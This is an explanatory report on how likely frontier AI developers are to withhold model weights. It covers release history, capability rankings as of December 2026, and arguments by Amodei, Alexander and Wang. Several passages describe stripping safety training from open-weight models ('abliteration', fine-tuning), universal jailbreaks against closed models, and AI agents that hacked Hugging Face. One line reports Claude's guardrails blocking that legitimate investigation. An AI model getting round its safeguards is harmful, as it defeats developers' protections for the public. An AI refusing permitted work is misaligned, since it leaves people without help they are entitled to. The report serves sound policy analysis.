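# How likely frontier AI developers are to withhold the weights of their most capable models

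## What withholding weights means and which models the question is about

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France have done this with many of their models. Others, such as Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, withhold the weights by keeping them on machines that they or their hosting partners control, and customers use the model over the internet. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them, so the choice matters more as models become able to do more harm. Whether the leading developers will withhold the weights of their most capable models depends on their written policies, on commercial and government pressure, and on what their rivals publish.

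### Weights, open-weight models and open-source software

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the stored numbers used in that arithmetic. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes them in a 2024 report as values that the model has learned from examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has about 117 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, and that training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The file fits on an ordinary laptop's drive and can be copied with one download.

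An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever its licence and however little the developer discloses about the training data. A closed model's weights stay with the developer and its hosting partners, so everyone else can use it only through a service. Access varies within both categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels, from no outside access, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to publication of the model with all its code and data. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call a two-way split "reductive, but useful", and they draw the line at the weights because a developer that releases them loses exclusive control over what others do with the model.

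Withholding is a developer's choice not to publish a model's weights, whether or not it sells access to the model. A withheld model can be a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users or a model used only inside the company. If someone stole a withheld model's weights, they could do with them what anyone can do with an open model's, but the model would still count as withheld because the developer chose not to publish them.

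Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. People can read and change the source code of open-source software, such as the Linux kernel, and reliably rebuild the working program. Weights contain no such readable code, and they do not allow anyone to repeat the training. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that an open-source AI system should provide the weights, the software that prepared the data, the software that trained the model, all the training data that the law allows the developer to share, and terms that leave users free. The organisation's volunteers found that Pythia and OLMo, two models from non-profit groups, met the definition, but that three other open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, did not.

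This difference matters less for the risks of release than one might expect, because running and altering a model takes only the weights. A user can alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. NTIA notes that this takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but they are hard to enforce against someone who has their own copy of the weights.

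### What a developer gives up by publishing

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer or a partner runs, so the developer can monitor how people use the model, ban an account, change the model for everyone, or switch it off.

Anthropic withdrew a released model and brought it back changed within three weeks in June 2026. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes a statement in which the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government lifted the controls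 on June 30. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a small program that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocked the reported way around the model's safeguards in more than 99% of cases.

Microsoft tried to recall an open-weight model in April 2024. Its researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people who had downloaded the model before the deletion put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

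The losses are easiest to see one at a time.

- **Monitoring.** In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that the company could find this partly because the model runs on a closed system that it oversees. The developer of an open-weight model sees nothing of what happens on a stranger's computer.
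- **Account bans.** Anthropic banned the accounts in question. Someone who runs a downloaded model has no account to lose.
- **Later patches.** The host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old one.
- **Recall.** A hosting site can take a model down, and UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts this as a useful way to slow its spread. It does not reach the copies that people already have. Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to ask.

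Takedowns probably work somewhat better against the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them and commercial data centres will answer legal requests that an anonymous hobbyist would ignore. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that at the frontier (the level of the world's most capable models at a given date), the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because such models are expensive to fine-tune and run. The researchers work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

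Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Any forecast about withholding therefore needs a date, since a model that is closed now may be open next month.

### Why safeguards do not survive publication

Many safeguards, the measures a developer takes against misuse, run outside the model. For example, the filter that screens requests before they reach the model and the system that flags suspicious accounts are separate programs on the host's server. A person who downloads the weights runs the model without those programs. Even if the developer publishes a filter alongside the model, the user can leave it out.

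Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights themselves to make the model decline certain requests, so the refusals are included in the download. But anyone who downloads the model can train it too. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes. Other techniques edit the weights directly. One result is an "abliterated" model, which no longer refuses anything. CBS News found more than 8,000 search results for that word on Hugging Face, though many will be variants of the same few models, and most of those models are too weak to be dangerous. Only one skilled person has to alter a model, since everyone else can download the altered version.

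Developers can build a more durable safeguard by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to unlock. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this filtering resisted malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences that developers add after training. However, a user can still give the model the missing information in a document, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

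Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch those flaws once they know of them. Users of open-weight models can also add safeguards, as when a bank installs a model and adds its own filters. But once the weights are published, the provider's safeguards bind only users who choose to keep them. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a paper summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), write that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable".

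### Three questions that sound alike

People who argue about whether "the best AI" will be open are often answering different questions.

1. Will a given developer publish the weights of its own best model?
2. Will the best model in the world be open-weight?
3. Will any model above a fixed level of danger be open-weight?

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a single score measures capability, and experts agree that a model becomes seriously dangerous at 150. Two firms, A and B, are the only developers.

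| Model | Score | When it first appears | Weights in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's older model | 152 | March 2027 | withheld |
| Firm B's older model | 152 | October 2027 | published that month |
| Firm B's best model | 158 | January 2028 | withheld |
| Firm A's best model | 165 | January 2028 | withheld |

In January 2028, neither firm has published the weights of its best model. The best model in the world, which scores 165, is closed, but anyone can download a model that scores 152, which is above the danger level.

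If the best model in the world is open, its developer has published its own best model. But a developer can also publish its best model while a closed rival stays well ahead, and if all models are still weak, every developer can publish everything without any open model reaching 150. Whether an open model reaches 150 also depends on how its capability is measured. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should be rated at the capability a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by further training. Under that rule, a published model that scores 147 as released and 151 after such training has reached 150.

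One company's decision to withhold weights does little to determine what the public can download, as a case from 2025 shows. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, had warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, observes in *Beyond the binary* that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. CFG concedes that these benchmarks do not match Anthropic's unpublished tests for dangerous abilities, so the comparison does not establish that R1 was equally dangerous.

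A fixed level of capability also gets easier to reach each year as chips and training methods improve. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, cite estimates that GPT-3, the strongest language model of mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and that an equally capable model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. As the cost falls, more developers can afford to match an earlier frontier model, and only one of them has to publish its weights to make that capability openly available. Open models can therefore reach a dangerous level of capability while still trailing closed ones. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander thinks closed models will probably stay about six months ahead, but he also reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within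 a year.

The likelihood of withholding is, strictly, the subject of the first question. Most of the reasons for caring about it belong to the third.

### Lag

Lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a capability level and the first open-weight model reaching it. In the invented example, a closed model first scores 152 in March 2027 and an open-weight model first does so in October 2027, so the lag at that level is seven months. In January 2028, the lag at 165 is still unknown because no open-weight model has reached that score.

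Open models can fall further behind the frontier in test points while their lag in months stays the same. If the frontier rises by 12 points a year, a seven-month lag leaves open models 7 points behind. If progress doubles in speed, the same lag leaves them 14 points behind, but any given danger would still reach the public seven months after it first appeared. Actual estimates of the lag vary with the test and the date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives several months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using 2025 data, gives up to about a year.

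### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from models and tools already available. Suppose 40 people a year break into hospital computers with the help of search engines, existing open models and whatever help they can get from closed ones. If a new open-weight model would raise that number to 50, its marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year. If a rival had already released the weights of an equally good model, the number would already be 50, and the new model's marginal risk would be close to zero.

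NTIA based its 2024 report on this idea. It counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from comparable closed models, from other technology or weaker AI, and from models whose weights are already published. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release an unsafe one. Tse and colleagues turn the idea into a sliding scale, with the heaviest testing for a release that would exceed the closed frontier and only light checks for one well below it.

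The method can miss risk that accumulates across releases. In the hospital example, if five developers each publish a model that adds 10 break-ins, the total rises from 40 to 90, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own release added only 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increments can compound. NTIA acknowledges a practical difficulty too. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after someone has released it.

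## What the leading developers have released and kept back

Before 2020, the leading AI developers usually published their best language models. Since then, the world's strongest model has nearly always been closed, and most open-weight models that approached it have come from developers trying to catch up. As of December 2026, about half of the main developers withhold their best model, including every developer at the top of the general rankings.

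### From GPT-2 to Muse Spark

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but declined to publish it in full. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It published a version less than a tenth of the size that month, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already trained and published their own copy in August. Google, the other leading developer of language models at the time, published BERT in 2018 and T5 in 2019 without such a delay.

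OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-3. It began selling access to the model through an API in June 2020. Google also withheld the weights of the largest language models it developed over the next two years.

Meta brought open-weight models back towards the frontier, at first by accident. In February 2023 it offered its Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Llama 1 therefore counts as withheld, even though the public had the weights. Meta then published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, each its best model at the time. The largest Llama 3.1 model came close to the best closed models on many tests.

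Chinese developers closed most of the remaining gap in 2025. DeepSeek's R1, published that January, matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests within weeks of o1's full release. In November, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked second to GPT-5 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) gives its score as 67. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models in August, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but withheld GPT-5's weights.

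In 2026 Meta replaced its Llama line with a new model, Muse Spark, and at first withheld the weights. In August it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims only that the model leads US open-weight models. In Meta's own results, it scored 76.4 on a coding test, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 85. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the release as a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that the stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through Meta's services.

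Mistral was one of two other developers that promised weights that autumn and delivered them. It opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. It did so on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the published model for three weeks longer than the preview, which raised its coding and cyber-defence scores. Its licence lets people alter the model and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Mistral.

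Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. They appeared on Hugging Face on 5 November, Beijing time, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. At full precision, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, nearly a hundred times as much as those of the larger gpt-oss model.

### The position in December 2026

The table compares thirteen developers. Scores in brackets come from the fifth version of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. The index combines nine tests, weighting office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning at 25% each. The last column gives the gap between a developer's best model and its best open-weight model, which is zero when they are the same model.

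| Developer | Best model | Weights public? | Best open-weight model | Difference in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | No | None | No open model to compare |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62) | No | gpt-oss-120b | At least 30 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (60) | No | Gemma models | At least 28 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder (50 or less) | No | Muse Spark Open | Unknown |
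| xAI | Grok 4.7 | No | Older Grok models | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | No | Other Qwen models | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | Yes | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (32) | Yes | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (32) | Yes | GLM-5.3 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Mistral Large 4 | 0 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Yes | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 |
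| Nvidia | Nemotron models | Yes | Nemotron models | 0 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |

Some of these table entries are more certain than others. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which draws on the developers' own announcements, lists the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as closed. The score for Fable 5.2 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57, so its score is calculated as 62.

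The entries marked "at least" and "or less" are bounds. In late October no model with published weights scored above 32, so the open models from OpenAI and Google must have scored 32 or less. Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder and ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon sixth with a score of 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Muse Wonder can have scored no more than 50.

Thinking Machines, an American start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, is the only developer whose status is unclear. PYMNTS reports that it and the Chinese search company Baidu released cheaper models in November and that Baidu published its weights, but does not say whether Thinking Machines did.

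### Counting by developer and by rank

Six of the thirteen developers withhold the weights of their most capable model, six publish them, and the remaining developer's practice is unclear.

Counting models by rank gives a different result. Artificial Analysis has scored at least eight closed models above Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. Results are similar on Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The top ten models in its general ranking for 23–29 November, published in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), are all closed. The highest-ranked Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3, is 22nd. On Arena's ranking for longer tasks that a model carries out by itself, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model and came 13th overall.

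Anthropic made six of the ten closed models at the top of Arena's ranking, Google made three and Meta made one. These are not ten separate decisions to withhold weights, because a company that decides once to keep its weights and then releases a new model every couple of months can fill half a leaderboard. The number of closed models at the top is good evidence about whether the best available model will be closed, but rather weak evidence about whether the next developer to reach the top would withhold its weights.

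Some users would also notice less of a gap than the ranks suggest. Kimi K3 scored 1488 on Arena, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1527. Under the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer Kimi K3's answer to Gemini 4 Carbon's about 44% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among the models Artificial Analysis measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computing tasks that is one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index.

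The gap on the index has moved around a good deal over the year, partly because the tests changed.

- In January 2026 the fourth version of the index started with GPT-5.2 at 51 and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, at 42, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.
- By 30 April the gap had narrowed to 6 points. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60, with models from Moonshot and Xiaomi tied at 54.
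- In late October it stood at 3 points on the old tests and 12 on the new ones, with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model both times.
- After Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November it reached 19.

The gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 overnight when Artificial Analysis changed its index, without any new model. The new version dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which Moonshot's own figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. It added a test of scientific research tasks on which Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Questions or answers that the test-makers keep private now account for 60% of the index. Open-weight models' scores would drop in about this way if their developers had tuned them more closely to public tests, though Artificial Analysis does not draw that conclusion. The 3-point gap probably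 understated how far behind the open models were, and the 12-point gap does not show a sudden slowdown in open development.

The gap's growth from 12 points to 19, by contrast, came about because a new closed model scored higher on the same tests. The gap also depends heavily on Moonshot. Until it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable models were 26 points behind the leader. If Moonshot had withheld those weights, the best of the other downloadable models would be 33 points behind Fable 5.2 on the October scores.

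### Whether developers stop publishing once they catch up

This history is better evidence that developers stop publishing their best model once they reach the frontier than that they publish it while they are behind, though a common reading is that it shows both. A company that is behind gains attention and outside help from a release, and it has less to lose.

Meta most clearly fits the pattern of publishing weights when behind and withholding them when near the front. It published its best Llama models while it trailed OpenAI and Google, and it now withholds Muse Wonder, which is fourth on Arena. But how near the front Meta is depends on the measure, since Muse Wonder was at least 8 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in late October. xAI fits the pattern only partly. It published Grok-1 in March 2024, when that model was well behind GPT-4, and withheld Grok 4, which led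 the Intelligence Index at its release in July 2025. But xAI has since fallen back and has not resumed publishing weights. Grok 4.7, whose weights are still private, entered Arena's ranking for website coding in 29th place.

Several developers have withheld the weights of their best models while trailing the leaders. Anthropic released its first Claude model without its weights in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but withholds those of Qwen4-Max, even though it is ninth in the website-coding ranking and Alibaba's best entry in the general ranking is 26th. Mistral sold its first Large model only as a service in February 2024, when it was behind OpenAI, but now publishes the weights of Large 4. Mistral had hardly gained on the leaders between the two releases, so catching up cannot explain the change.

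OpenAI also fits poorly with the idea that developers publish the weights of their best models only when they are behind. GPT-2 was among the strongest language models in the world when OpenAI published its full weights, after withholding them for nine months. OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its best models with GPT-3.

Moonshot comes closest to being a counterexample. It published the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking when that model ranked second in the world. Its successor, Kimi K3, ranked third on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the company promised to release the weights within the month. Moonshot has therefore reached the frontier twice, if the frontier means the top three. But none of the six developers that now publish their best models (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Mistral and Nvidia) has ever ranked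 first, so nobody has yet seen whether any of them would publish the strongest model in the world.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a policy that sorts models into three levels of risk. The strictest level covers models whose risks reach those of the world's frontier models, and DeepSeek will publish the weights of such a model only if it has documented a margin of safety, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The summary also restates the company's commitment to open weights. Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA* treats the policy as a real change, because DeepSeek had until then published the weights of nearly all its main models. The policy makes it harder for DeepSeek to publish weights at the frontier than behind it, which roughly fits the pattern. However, its levels depend on particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, so a model could lead a general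 capability index and still fall into a lower level.

Among the developers in the table, the top three on the Intelligence Index all withhold the weights of their best models. Of the nine others whose status is clear, six publish theirs and three do not. A top rank has therefore been a very good predictor of withholding since 2020, while a lower rank is a weaker predictor of publication. Few companies have changed their practice as they caught up. Meta is the best example, and xAI is a partial one. The companies at the top also have the most paying customers, so it is impossible to separate the effect of rank from the effect of revenue using this record alone.

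### Forecasts

Forecasters have said a fair amount about how far open-weight models will trail closed ones and very little about which companies will publish their weights. Scott Alexander's six-month estimate forecasts the lag and is compatible with Meta publishing everything or nothing. The betting site Polymarket has run contracts on which company will have the best model at the end of a given month, settled by Arena's rankings. Because the likely winners all withhold their weights, these odds give some indication of whether the best model will be open, but they do not measure the chance that any company will change its policy.

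Of the twelve developers in the table whose current status is clear, only Meta had a different status a year earlier. In December 2025 its best released model, Llama 4 Maverick, was open-weight, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba already withheld the weights of their best models and the other six already published theirs. One change among twelve companies gives a rough rate of 8% a year, but so few cases are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%. The companies also react to one another, so a single event, such as a serious attack carried out with an open-weight model, could lead several of them to change policy at once.

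## The view that the most capable models will stay closed

People who expect the best models to stay closed usually argue that models are becoming able to help people cause catastrophes, and that no known safeguard remains effective once a model's weights are published. They conclude that a developer that takes its own safety policy seriously must withhold the weights of any model that reaches a level of dangerous capability at which the policy requires new measures. Most leading developers also have a commercial reason to withhold weights, because they make their money by selling access to their models.

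Shakeel Hashim made nearly the whole argument for this view in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* in December 2025. DeepSeek had just published V3.2 without reporting any safety tests, and had placed it slightly behind the best American models. Hashim wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to helping novices make biological weapons. He added that guardrails on open-weight models are "trivial to remove" and that a published model "can't be taken back". He thought V3.2 itself was probably too weak to be dangerous, and he wanted developers to test such models before publishing them rather than stop publishing them.

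### From dangerous abilities to withheld weights

The best evidence that models are becoming dangerous is their skill at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that the best human bug hunters would struggle to spot, and write programs to exploit them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the model on his website in June as proof that frontier models "pose very real risks to cybersecurity". In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

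There is less evidence on biological weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern, but this is a judgement about what could happen, and developers have overestimated dangers before. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 proved overblown, although it finds Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview credible.

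Few people dispute the second step, and even DeepSeek accepts much of it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) reports that the company's new policy is to test, without the guardrails that run on its own servers, every model it may publish. As an example of the harm that can follow a release, Hashim cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after it was released that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate widely.

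Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, replied in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that closed models have vulnerabilities too, and that people can fix flaws they can see. Gilbert has a point about companies that want to run a model securely, but his reply does not cover users who want the model to cause harm.

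The third step does not always hold, because publishing a dangerous model adds little risk once a rival has published an equally dangerous one. Hashim feared that American companies would reason this way: "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?" The argument is therefore strongest for the world's most capable model and weaker for models further down the rankings.

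Thresholds can also justify releasing a model's weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models after training copies of them to be as dangerous as it could. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that these copies performed worse than o3, an earlier closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

A company loses less by withholding a model's weights if it can still sell access to the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how both companies give only selected customers access to their best hacking models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still depend on selling access to closed models.

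A developer can also use a model internally without offering it to customers. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic staff were heavily using the unreleased "Model 2" in August 2026 and that the company had no plans to offer it to customers. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, so Model 2 is poor evidence that developers are withholding models because they are dangerous.

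### Who predicts withholding and who wants it

Someone can expect developers to withhold their best weights without wanting them to. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, predicts that open weights will not last but does not campaign against them. Amodei wants rules that would often lead to withholding, but he makes no forecast in his statement on open weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says withholding is his company's usual practice.

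#### Amodei and Anthropic

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. The Next Web reports that Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, attributed this to the company's "corporate economic strategy". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the critics on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

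Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company secretly trains for the army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have seriously flawed aims. He thinks open-weight models may make these risks worse, because developers cannot easily guard, monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning legitimate American businesses from using Chinese open models would not help, because they are unlikely to be the attackers.

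Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. These tests would determine whether a given open model is too dangerous. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He writes that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

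These rules would probably weigh more heavily on open models than on closed ones, even though they sound neutral, because a tester can give credit for filters on the developer's servers only if the model is closed. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that fail the tests. He proposed this in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and again on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Until someone invents a safeguard that still works after the weights are published, such a law would probably keep the weights of the most dangerous models private. Amodei concedes that the testing would have to be global to work, and would need China's agreement.

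Gurley's suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out, because Anthropic's safety arguments mostly favor policies that also serve its commercial interests. Amodei did oppose a ban that he said would have protected American AI companies from competition, but the chip controls and distillation measures he supports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

#### Alexander

In an August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that open-weight AI "probably won't be long-term sustainable". He expects governments to end it. In his view, the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one. He predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI".

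Alexander expects the first disaster to be fairly small because AI will make attackers somewhat more effective before it makes them vastly more effective. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. A model that doubled an attacker's effectiveness might mean that a campaign of anthrax letters killed two people instead of one, and he thinks even that would bring a ban. He admits that AI might progress so fast that nobody attempts an attack while models are only moderately helpful, in which case the first warning could be a catastrophe. He thinks hacking will probably get people's attention first.

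Alexander does not want to spend political effort on a ban now. He argues that supporters of open weights are numerous and determined, and that they are right to say owning a model protects people from depending on a few companies. He reports that most AI safety organisations have also quietly stayed neutral.

His prediction depends on the public blaming open weights for the attack. Their role may be hard to establish, because no company can see what people do with a downloaded model. In the most famous AI attack of 2026, by contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because Claude's guardrails blocked the work, as CBS News reports. An American ban also would not bind a developer in China, so it could end Meta's open releases while Moonshot's continued.

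#### Wang and Meta

Wang said in October 2026 that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's paraphrase of a Bloomberg report. He had explained the safety concern in June, after Muse Spark set off internal alerts about biological risk during its development. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports him saying that Meta has many ways to reduce such risks when it puts a model into a product, but that "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model". A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had written that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", in a letter reproduced in ProductGeeks' *Meta is getting personal..again*.

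Meta came close to breaking this pattern in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. But the model was no longer Meta's best by the time it published the weights as Muse Spark Open. Meta had released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 in September without deciding whether to publish its weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. It had also announced its closed Wonder models three days before it published Muse Spark Open, as Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports.

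Wang also expects open-source AI to dominate the sector. This is consistent with withholding Muse Wonder, because the most widely used models need not be the most capable.

### What the view depends on

The argument fails if developers can remove a model's dangerous abilities and keep its useful ones. Amodei himself mentions research by Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. In principle, a developer could confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model and publish the rest. This seems more likely to work for biology than for hacking. Most customers don't need a model that understands dangerous viruses, but a programmer who wants help fixing security flaws needs a model that can find them.

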